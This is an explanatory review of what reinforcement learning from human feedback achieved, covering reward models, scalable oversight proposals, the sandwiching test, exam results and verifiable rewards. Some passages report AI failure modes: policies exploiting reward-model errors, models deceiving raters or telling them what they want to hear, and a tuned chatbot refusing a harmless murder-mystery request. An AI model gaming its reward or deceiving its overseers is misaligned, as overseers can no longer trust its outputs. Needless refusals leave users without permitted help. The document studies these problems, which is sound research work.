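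In 2022, results were mixed on whether separate verdicts make a better reward model. WebGPT's raters recorded verdicts on support and coherence as well as an overall choice, but training a reward model to predict some of these verdicts too did not make it significantly better at predicting the overall choice. Sparrow's preference model did improve when it also learned to predict whether the evidence supported an answer. Sparrow's clearer advantage was that the researchers could see which rules were failing.

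### What reinforcement learning added

Most of the headline results compare a finished system with an untrained model or with people, so they combine the effects of several training stages. InstructGPT provides the clearest evidence for the last stage. Its 175B version won about 73 percent of comparisons against a supervised model of the same size. That figure is only approximate, since it is slightly higher than the 71 percent win rate against GPT-3 with a good prompt, a weaker opponent.

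The truthfulness gains also came mainly from reinforcement learning. By an automatic measure on TruthfulQA, the share of true and informative answers was 25 percent for GPT-3, 27 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 69 percent for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overstated the gains from reinforcement learning, and they describe the improvement found by human raters as small but significant. The reinforcement learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about twelve times as much as supervised fine-tuning but less than 2 percent of what it took to pretrain GPT-3.

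Anthropic's project started reinforcement learning from a model trained to behave as if a prompt with examples of good conversations were always present. The gains over that model therefore came from reinforcement learning. The project had no ordinary supervised stage, and nobody measured how much a good set of written demonstrations would have helped.

In the two projects with sources, reinforcement learning contributed less than best-of-n sampling, a simpler method that draws n outputs and keeps the one the same reward model scores highest, without further training the policy. Raters preferred WebGPT after reinforcement learning to the supervised version 58 percent of the time. They preferred the supervised version's best of 64 answers to its single answers 68 percent of the time, and combining the two methods added little. Reinforcement learning's lead over the supervised version was originally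 larger, but careful tuning of the supervised version closed much of the gap.

GopherCite's results have a similar pattern, with the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported at each stage:

| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
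| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score of the first answer by about 10 points on both sets. Selection raised the supervised model's score by 30 points on Natural Questions and by more than 20 on ELI5. These figures come from only 115 and 121 questions, so each has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the difference between the two best systems on Natural Questions could be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning alone had helped little on ELI5, where the original Gopher reached 42.1 percent with a good prompt and an automatic method for finding quotations.

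Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection did better than reinforcement learning. A model with 64 attempts can visit many more pages and judge them in hindsight. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers like those that selection produces, and reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied. However, selection takes more computation to use, because it generates 64 answers to every question, while a policy trained with reinforcement learning generates one. The gains from both methods depended on the reward model, and therefore on the comparisons used to train it.

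WebGPT's figures also suggest that raters' time is better spent comparing answers than writing them, a question the summarization work left open. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the demonstrations took some 1,500 hours in total and the comparisons some 3,600. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the supervised model's reward-model score by about 0.13, equivalent to winning 53 percent of comparisons with the model trained on half as many. To match the 58 percent win rate from reinforcement learning at that rate, contractors would have had to write more than five times as many demonstrations, which would have taken roughly 7,000 extra hours. This is a rough estimate that extends the trend well beyond the measured range.

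In Sparrow, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both reduced rule-breaking, and choosing among several replies consistently raised preference ratings. But two trained versions did no better than the original model with a prompt at supporting their answers with evidence. The prompted model did so 70 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a supervised version and 68 percent for a version with reinforcement learning that chose between two replies.

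### Tasks that a rater can judge in minutes

All of these projects gave raters something short to judge. Half of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model were no longer than 64 tokens, and OpenAI capped the answers at about 1,000. Anthropic's raters chose the next reply in a chat, and Sparrow's held one conversation about one rule. WebGPT's procedure was the most demanding, but its raters needed only about ten minutes to compare two answers with their sources. GopherCite's raters read a quotation instead of a web page.

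Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip evaluations that required expertise they did not have. One of Anthropic's example replies makes mistakes about the origin of the word "gaol" that most readers would miss without a reference book. Bai and colleagues conclude that training stops penalizing errors once they become that subtle. None of the five projects trained a model on work that a specialist would need hours to check.

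## What did researchers expect human feedback to do for hard tasks?

Many of the researchers who ran these projects regarded short, easily judged tasks as a starting point. When they wrote about what should come next, between 2018 and 2023, they often mixed three expectations. The first was that RLHF would make models usable, so that they applied the abilities they already had to whatever a person asked. The second was that it would teach them new skills. The third and boldest was that some extension of it would train models on work that people cannot judge by themselves. The distinction matters because success with the first is weak evidence for the third.

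### Usable models

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues conjectured that RLHF could work on any task where people can compare samples. They expected it to scale better than imitation to tasks where writing a good example takes great skill or a lot of time.

Bai and colleagues were more cautious in 2022. They expected human feedback to help most with intuitions that are hard to formalize, so they recommended tasks as familiar to raters as possible. Conversation fits that description much better than specialist work does. They looked to other methods for honesty, since many sources of truth do not depend on human judgement and might train a model more efficiently.

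The expected gains in usability came quickly. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the company's customers on average already preferred InstructGPT to the pretrained models, though some found its answers much less creative. Training InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

Reinforcement learning's contribution is less clear. Paul Christiano, who had led the team behind the 2020 summarization work, argued in 2023 that imitation learning worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. He thought ChatGPT would have made much the same impression if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had also improved a great deal, but neither of them had a controlled comparison.

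### New skills

In 2022, the main question about skills was whether RLHF would damage them. Bai and colleagues found that it lowered their small models' scores on standard language tests. It raised the scores of their 13B and 52B models when the questions came without worked examples, and left them unchanged when examples were included. Conversational RLHF also made models already fine-tuned on code better at programming. Bai and colleagues presumed that these models had become more usable because they were better at following instructions in general. Their data contained no programming lessons that could have taught the skill itself.

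Researchers expected raters' preferences to teach models new skills, but this has mostly not happened. The large later gains in mathematics and programming came from verifiable rewards, as the next section describes.

### Recursive reward modeling

Stiennon and colleagues next wanted to take on tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output. They suggested training models to help people evaluate it, an idea two groups had already worked out in 2018.

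In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them then at DeepMind, set out the approach that became OpenAI's main direction. They assumed that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They acknowledged that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, but thought it would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation.

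Recursive reward modeling first trains an agent, A₁, on a simple task with ordinary reward modeling. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and so on. Suppose the final agent is meant to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every reward would take the user far too long, so other agents summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel, and developers can train the helpers on them with human feedback. The user reads the helpers' reports and then judges the novel.

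Leike and colleagues supported the second assumption with an analogy from complexity theory. For some problems, such as finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even though finding one may take extremely long. Ordinary reward modeling resembles these problems because the agent looks for an output x that satisfies the user's test φ(x), written ∃x φ(x). Adding a helper gives ∃x ∀y φ(x,y), where the agent proposes x and the helper responds with y. Each further helper adds another alternation of "there is" and "for all", and with enough alternations such formulas cover almost everything that mathematicians care about. However, the analogy assumes that the test φ is always right, and raters are often wrong.

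The researchers left two problems open. One is whether an agent's mistakes grow as they pass up the chain or whether training can dampen them. The other is that the parts of the evaluation must together cover every aspect of the task, because the policy may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. A written rubric with a missing criterion has the same problem.

### Amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) began with tasks they called "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. No single person can take in enough information to judge a transit plan well, and seeing how the system performs takes about ten years.

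In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into subquestions, having several copies of the model answer them, and combining the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The person can use the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. For a transit plan, the subquestions might cover usefulness, cost and risk, each of which divides further, and the person decides how much weight each consideration gets. A weighted rubric divides up a judgement in much the same way, except that someone fixes the criteria and weights before seeing the output.

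Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item would end up after up to 63 shuffles. To find its position after 32 shuffles, one can ask where it goes after 16, then ask the same question from that position. With such divisions the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples.

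In these experiments, a short program took the person's place, and every puzzle could be divided in a known way. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not show whether people can divide up real tasks.

### Summarizing books in parts

Three years later, OpenAI tried a real task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. Raters compared summaries at each level using only the text the model had been given, so they never had to read the whole book. Collecting judgements on entire books would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point.

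For the final test, two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and scored the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best 175B model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 percent scored 5, a score raters also gave some human-written summaries. On average, the model's summaries scored far below the human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events.

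Reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised fine-tuning at 175B parameters, but training on every level of the recursion worked only about as well as training on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them. The last 175B model to train on all levels was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues suspected that errors in the lower summaries compounded as the model combined them.

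Some errors came from dividing the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage. The higher-level summaries might also miss a detail that matters only at the end of a mystery, or a resentment that builds through many small moments. A rater who checks a summary only against its own passage cannot catch these omissions.

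WebGPT had given only indirect evidence about how best to use raters' time, and this experiment tested the question directly. Wu and colleagues had the same raters write and compare summaries, then trained 6B models on this data and evaluated them on single passages. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons only matched supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data for each method, reinforcement learning was clearly better. A comparison also took a third as long as writing a summary, so after the first several thousand examples, an hour spent on comparisons was much more useful than an hour spent writing.

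### Critiques written by a model

The other trial tested whether a model could point out flaws that raters miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used summaries that answered a question about a passage, such as "What is the story's setting?" They fine-tuned a model on human-written critiques, then asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some raters worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

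The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from people who planted a flaw that was hard to detect. The planted flaws are the best test because the researchers knew what a careful reader should find.

| | Raters alone | Raters with model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average score for model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
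| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid by the writer of the flawed summary | 73% | 71% |

Raters found about 50 percent more flaws with the model's help and took little extra time. The share of valid critiques hardly fell, which suggests that raters were not simply accepting whatever the model proposed. They still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, and presents this as a promising sign for supervising difficult work. Less encouragingly, Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to judge whether an answer contained a flaw, and found no clear sign that its ability to name flaws in words was catching up with this ability as models grew. A model might therefore be able to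 tell that an answer is bad without being able to show a rater why.

Nobody trained a policy on the assisted judgements. Saunders and colleagues first tried helping raters compare two answers, the form of judgement that RLHF uses, but found this harder to work with and switched to counting flaws. They also did not know whether the trends they found would hold under reinforcement learning, which would push the summarizer toward flaws that the critic misses.

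### Plans and doubts

OpenAI built its alignment plan of August 2022 around this work. The plan said RLHF had a "fundamental limitation" because it relies on people to evaluate accurately what the model does. People were still fairly good at this, but OpenAI expected them to struggle to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and models might learn to tell them what they wanted to hear. Its main remedy was recursive reward modeling, which trains models to help people evaluate work that is too hard to judge directly. The first examples were the book summarizer, WebGPT and the critique model, and OpenAI was preparing a set of coding tasks that people could not reliably judge alone. It also warned that subtle biases in the assisting models could spread through the evaluations they supported.

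A year before that plan, Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a stricter test of progress. She argued that GPT-3 had probably been trained on enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but that it tended to imitate those strangers. The challenge was to get a model to use such information when the people training it knew less about the subject. To pass her test, a model had to improve beyond what its raters could recognize, not just beat human-written examples as the 2020 summarizer did. She knew of no published work that had achieved this.

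Ajeya Cotra's proposed experiment, "sandwiching", uses a model that knows more about a subject than one group of people and less than another. The less expert group trains the model with whatever tools and assistance help them, and the experts only check the result. For example, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could.

Neither of OpenAI's trials passed this test. The book summaries were worse than summaries by people who had read the books, and the critiques helped raters with short texts that they could have checked themselves by reading more carefully. Both results show that assistance can save time or catch oversights, but they are much weaker evidence that it can replace knowledge the rater lacks.

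One reader of Cotra's post expected sandwiching to fail because the model would learn to look good to its supervisors without being good. He compared it to a business owner who knows what the business needs and hires a lawyer, who knows the law, to write a contract. Even after centuries of practice, an owner who is also a legal expert still gets a better contract than one who relies on a lawyer. Cotra agreed that the danger was serious, but thought that trying sandwiching would help researchers find ways around it.

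Christiano said in 2023 that he had expected since 2015 that simple versions of RLHF would run into difficulties and might not work, because consequences are hard to evaluate. He worked on it because amplification and similar ideas needed the same machinery for learning from judgements that take a lot of effort to collect. Some safety researchers thought this had been a mistake, since RLHF made AI more profitable and hid bad behavior that developers would otherwise have had to fix more deeply. Christiano replied that developers would soon have adopted RLHF anyway, and that researchers learned more about its failures from working systems than they could from arguments.

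In July 2023, Casper, Davies and 30 colleagues surveyed those failures in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and argued that some were built into the method. People want different things, so a model trained on their judgements learns to win the approval of whoever gives the feedback, and a capable model can learn to do so by deception. The researchers wanted developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards and to disclose more about how they used it.

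OpenAI had reached a similar view of human supervision by then. That same month it announced a "superalignment" team, arguing that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves and that methods relying on such supervision would not scale. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike, who had moved to OpenAI and co-led the team, described its plan to train a roughly human-level AI researcher and ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. The plan had a deadline of mid-2027 and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured. People would still have to judge the AI researcher's work. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that they could, on the same assumption Leike had made in 2018, that evaluating alignment research should be much easier than producing it.

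## Where did the gains stop?

RLHF changed how much raters liked a model's answers far more than it changed what the model could do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), raters preferred GPT-4's answer to that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 70.2 percent of 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. OpenAI had trained both models with human feedback, so preference was still rising from one generation to the next, as it had risen with model size in the summarization work. But GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams rose only from 73.7 percent before RLHF to 74.0 percent after.

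### GPT-4's exams

The average hides larger movements on individual exams:

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Questions | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Medical self-assessment (MKSAP) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
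| SAT writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, with no obvious pattern by subject. The quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, rose by 10 points, while AP Calculus fell by 9. Most of the large swings were on short exams. The chemistry olympiad score rose by seven questions, and the SAT writing score fell by three. Chance could account for much of these changes. On the four longest exams, MKSAP and three sommelier tests, no score moved by more than about 3 points.

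The test left little room for RLHF to help. OpenAI's prompt included several solved questions in the same format, so the pretrained model could see what a good answer looked like without having learned to follow instructions. OpenAI did not publish a similar comparison for essays and other free-response questions, which it had phrased as plain requests. That phrasing would have favored the model trained to follow requests. The table is therefore good evidence about knowledge and short reasoning, but no evidence about whether RLHF improved GPT-4's essays. OpenAI does report that post-training made GPT-4 more factual.

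### Losses, and a repair

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a story; and on French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give developers a reason to use models trained without RLHF.

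The researchers addressed this by continuing to pretrain the model during reinforcement learning. For every output the policy generated, they also had it predict eight samples of ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and they combined the two sets of updates. Raters liked the resulting model just as much. Its scores recovered on all the affected tests and passed GPT-3's on HellaSwag, though they stayed below GPT-3's on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising the KL penalty, the more obvious way to keep a policy near its starting point, worked worse. It reduced reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

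Except on trivia questions, Bai and colleagues avoided performance losses in Anthropic's 13B and 52B models without mixing in pretraining text. They note that all their feedback came from conversations with 52B models, which may partly explain why only the small models did worse.

RLHF improved the programming scores of Anthropic's code models across a range of sampling settings, but Bai and colleagues call the gain modest. Adding a couple of code examples to the prompt raised the original code model's score slightly more than RLHF did. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes a model's own code worse.

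### New skill or better use of an old one?

A prompt cannot teach a model to program, so if a prompt recovers the whole gain from RLHF, the model must already have had the ability, and RLHF made it easier to reach. Two studies from 2023 examined how much of the apparent benefit of post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) arises this way.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves. On 300 test prompts, raters found LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time. Against DaVinci003, a model OpenAI had trained with RLHF, the figure was 65 percent. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model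 learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and afterwards learns only which format to use when interacting with people.

These percentages count ties in LIMA's favor, and raters still preferred GPT-4 outright more than half the time. The systems were also built on different pretrained models, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The study comes close to testing Christiano's claim that good example dialogues would have done nearly as well as RLHF commercially, and its results support that claim more strongly for the 2022 generation of models than for GPT-4.

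*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) removed the difference in starting points by comparing Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat, which had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, with the pretrained Llama-2-70b it came from. The pretrained model received only a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polite assistant. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, depth and safety. The prompted model averaged 4.74 and the trained one 4.67. Some of the trained model's problems came from excessive caution, such as refusing to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. With the smaller Llama-2-7b, the trained model scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33.

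"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" measured which words post-training changes. It took answers written by the tuned models and checked how highly the pretrained model ranked each token, given the text before it. The pretrained model ranked the same token first 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens that differed most were openings, connecting words and disclaimers, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". But because the pretrained model was given the tuned model's answer up to that point, the measurement shows how well it continues a good answer, not whether it would have started one. A single different token can also determine whether a calculation is correct.

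The open models that Lin and colleagues tested were all weak on mathematics and coding, whether prompted or tuned, and the researchers thought tuning might still be necessary for those tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) supports this. It found that a model learned a task's style and format from about 100 examples, but its reasoning kept improving with more examples. It also warns that when models judge answers to mathematics questions, they can prefer a chatbot-style answer from a model that is poor at mathematics, which is a reason to be careful with win rates like LIMA's.

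Making an existing ability easier to use can still be very useful. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how many bits of information it takes to adapt a model to a given level of performance. Post-training raised the small open model SmolLM3's score on mathematical reasoning from 58.4 to 82.8 percent and sharply cut the number of bits needed to get the model to perform at its best. Someone typing a question gets little use from an ability that takes gigabytes of adaptation to bring out. But SmolLM3's post-training included more than training on human preferences, so the figures don't show how much RLHF alone contributes.

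Most of the evidence on RLHF between 2019 and 2023 suggests that its gains came from models making better use of skills they already had. These gains were largest when the pretrained model had no examples to follow, and they shrank or disappeared when it had some.

### Human judgement of mathematics

Perhaps exam scores did not move because nobody rewarded exam skills. The raters for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's models judged chat and writing, and OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for its exams. Mathematics is a better test, because researchers trained models on judgements of mathematical work, and a program could check the same answers.

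*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a 2022 DeepMind paper by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, compared three rewards using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The model wrote up to 96 candidate solutions to each problem, some were selected using one of the rewards, and the model then learned to imitate those, for up to five rounds. The first reward checked only the final answer. The second was a reward model trained on such checks to predict whether a solution would end up right. The third was a reward model trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

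| Reward used in reinforcement learning | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, reward model choosing from 96 |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| Check of the final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| Reward model trained on answer checks | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| Reward model trained on human marks | 34.4% | 12.9% |

Reinforcement learning cut the error rate on single attempts by at most ten points, and hardly at all when a reward model chose among 96 attempts. WebGPT and GopherCite had shown the same pattern for answers with sources. Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference when it started from the pretrained model with five examples in its prompt. With the better reward, it cut errors on one attempt from 54.3 to 31.5 percent, almost exactly the supervised model's rate.

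Final-answer checks were the least effective of the three rewards, and they also missed bad reasoning. One model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but one of its steps was "there are 2 days in a day". When the prompted model was trained on final-answer checks, 12.4 percent of its solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. Training it on the reward model instead lowered this to 5.5 percent. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model, though trained only on final answers, agreed more often with the human marks for each step than with the answer checks. They suspect it was easier for the model to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer.

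OpenAI then tried human marking on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labeled 800,000 individual steps in solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, and the researchers trained GPT-4-based reward models on such labels. When they used the best one to choose among many solutions, they solved 78 percent of the test problems, compared with about 72 percent using a reward model trained only on final answers and about 70 percent taking the most common answer. The researchers did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment measures how well the reward model selects, not what a policy could have learned from it.

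### What verifiable rewards did

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a much larger gain in *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, using reinforcement learning with automatic checks of the answer and its format. During training, R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent correct on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematical olympiad qualifying exam with whole-number answers. Taking the most common of many answers raised its score to 86.7 percent. DeepSeek's full recipe, which added supervised examples and further training, reached 79.8 percent on single attempts.

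GPT-4's 0.3-point gain and R1-Zero's 55-point gain don't measure the same thing, because DeepSeek both trained and tested on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues did too, so their work is a fairer comparison. DeepSeek got its result with the kind of reward that had helped Uesato's group least.

By late 2026 AI systems had gone far beyond school competitions, settling long-open mathematical conjectures with proofs that a computer program could check. Verifiable rewards probably contributed, but so did better pretraining, larger models and far more computing per problem. The proofs therefore don't show how much any one training method added.

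Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, to test whether training on verifiable rewards teaches a model new skills or brings out old ones. If training only makes the model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce, pass@1 rises while pass@32 stays the same, which they call sharpening. Several studies reported this pattern.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, traced the effect to the supervised stage. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning with a final-answer check to versions saved along the way. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly to a pretrained version, but after supervised fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. It took a version that had seen only 4 billion tokens of text from about 2 percent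 correct to about 18 percent, though some runs at that early stage failed to improve. A model that gets 2 percent correct can't have much hidden mathematical skill, so this is fair evidence that reinforcement learning can build skill as well as bring it out, although the model was very small and the problems were easy.

Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. GPT-4's flat exam average therefore seems less likely to be specific to human feedback. Reinforcement learning seems to improve mainly what its reward covers, whether the reward comes from raters or an answer key.

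### Why was the gap so wide?

One explanation is that an exact check may be a better reward than a learned judgement over a long run. In the DeepMind experiment, training on the exact check gave worse results than training on either reward model. But a policy that trains for long enough against a learned reward model finds and exploits its mistakes, and DeepSeek gave this as a reason for not using one for R1-Zero. A final-answer check has loopholes too, as the face masks show, but a policy can raise its score on such problems only by getting more answers right.

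The amount of training also differed. InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 outputs for about 31,000 prompts, about eight per prompt, and DeepMind's training ran for at most five rounds. R1-Zero's AIME score kept climbing over thousands of updates. More training can't be the whole explanation, because Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, and the final scores still depended heavily on the pretrained model. Pretrained models that did better when allowed many attempts also did better after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger. DeepSeek had a far stronger pretrained model than DeepMind had in 2022, which probably explains some of the difference between their results.

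The last candidate is long reasoning. The policies of 2019 to 2023 mostly answered at once, and even DeepMind's wrote only a few lines of working for each problem. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and it began to recheck and correct its own steps without having been shown examples of this. Longer reasoning raised the chance of a correct answer, so the reward favored it. Long reasoning is therefore partly a result of training on verifiable rewards rather than a separate cause, and DeepSeek's experiment cannot separate their effects. Human feedback would have had difficulty producing the same habit, because raters compared finished answers that they could read in minutes. Thousands of words of arithmetic checks would have given them more to read without necessarily making the answer look better.

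## How accurate could reward models become?

A policy eventually exploits a reward model's mistakes, so the method's prospects depend partly on how many mistakes the model makes. Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on comparisons not used to train it, as the percentage in which the model gives the higher score to the output the rater chose. Guessing would give 50 percent.

### Early reward models matched a single rater

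Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, gaining 5 points would take about 23 times as many comparisons or a model seven times as large.

The 6.7B reward model, trained on Reddit posts, also predicted raters' choices between news summaries 66.5 percent of the time. Raters agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time. Both figures are low because many of the summaries were about equally good. When raters edited summaries to improve them, the reward model preferred the edited version 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of raters preferred it 84.1 percent of the time. The reward model preferred an original summary to a version that reversed people's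 roles in the story 97.2 percent of the time.

The InstructGPT results were similar, on a much wider range of requests. Raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. To test whether a reward model learned only the habits of its own raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups and trained on four at a time. Accuracy was 72.4 percent for raters whose comparisons were in the training data and 69.6 percent for the group left out. By 2022, a reward model could predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater could.

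### Is rater agreement a ceiling?

A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, though many machine learning researchers have assumed otherwise. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested this by simulating two raters who made random errors and training a model on labels from both. On a standard score from 0 to 1, the model reached 0.67 against the raters' labels, while the raters reached 0.58 against each other's. An earlier review had found 20 real systems that also agreed with raters more than the raters agreed with each other. This can happen because a model that learns from many labels can average out their random errors.

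The InstructGPT figures allow an estimate of how much room this leaves. Assume that every comparison has one right answer, that each rater finds it with probability p, and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 72.6 percent gives a p of about 0.836, since 0.836² is 0.699 and 0.164² is 0.027. Each rater is therefore right about 84 percent of the time. A reward model that is right with probability q matches a rater's choice under the same conditions:

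match = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

InstructGPT's reward model matched its raters' choices 72.4 percent of the time, which implies that it picked the better response about 83 percent of the time (q ≈ 0.83), about as often as a single rater. Measured against raters left out of training, its q is about 0.79. A majority vote among three raters would be right about 93 percent of the time. A perfect reward model would match a single rater's choices 84 percent of the time, 11 points more than InstructGPT's did.

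The summarization data provide a partial check. Raters agreed with each other, and with the researchers, on about 72 percent of comparisons. The majority choice of three raters agreed with the researchers on 77 percent, close to the 78 percent the formula predicts if researchers are as accurate as raters. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible. Removing labels that raters were unsure of made the reward model worse, and removing raters who often disagreed with the others didn't help. Both results would be expected if many of the errors average out.

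### Shared errors and differences of taste

Raters can also agree on the wrong answer. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, they consistently chose copied sentences over summaries that the researchers thought were better, and the formula would have counted this consistency as accuracy.

If one comparison in ten misled every rater, overall agreement of 72.6 percent would mean that each rater was right only 73 percent of the time. A majority of three would be right 82 percent of the time, instead of the 93 percent expected if raters erred independently, and adding more raters could not raise that above 90 percent. A reward model trained on their choices would learn the shared errors, which would raise its measured accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth, but that does not hold for a model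 that has learned its raters' shared mistakes.

InstructGPT's second group of raters, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, more often than the screened group. The formula implies they were right 87 percent of the time. Agreement figures alone can't show whether they were better judges or relied more on the same obvious features.

The assumption of one right answer is also doubtful, because raters may want different things. The formula still works if "right" means only "more popular", so it can't distinguish an error from a minority taste. For summaries, much of the disagreement could be resolved. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed on 65 to 80 percent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 percent of those they had discussed. But they shared a purpose for the summary, and people asking an assistant for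 advice or a poem may not share one.

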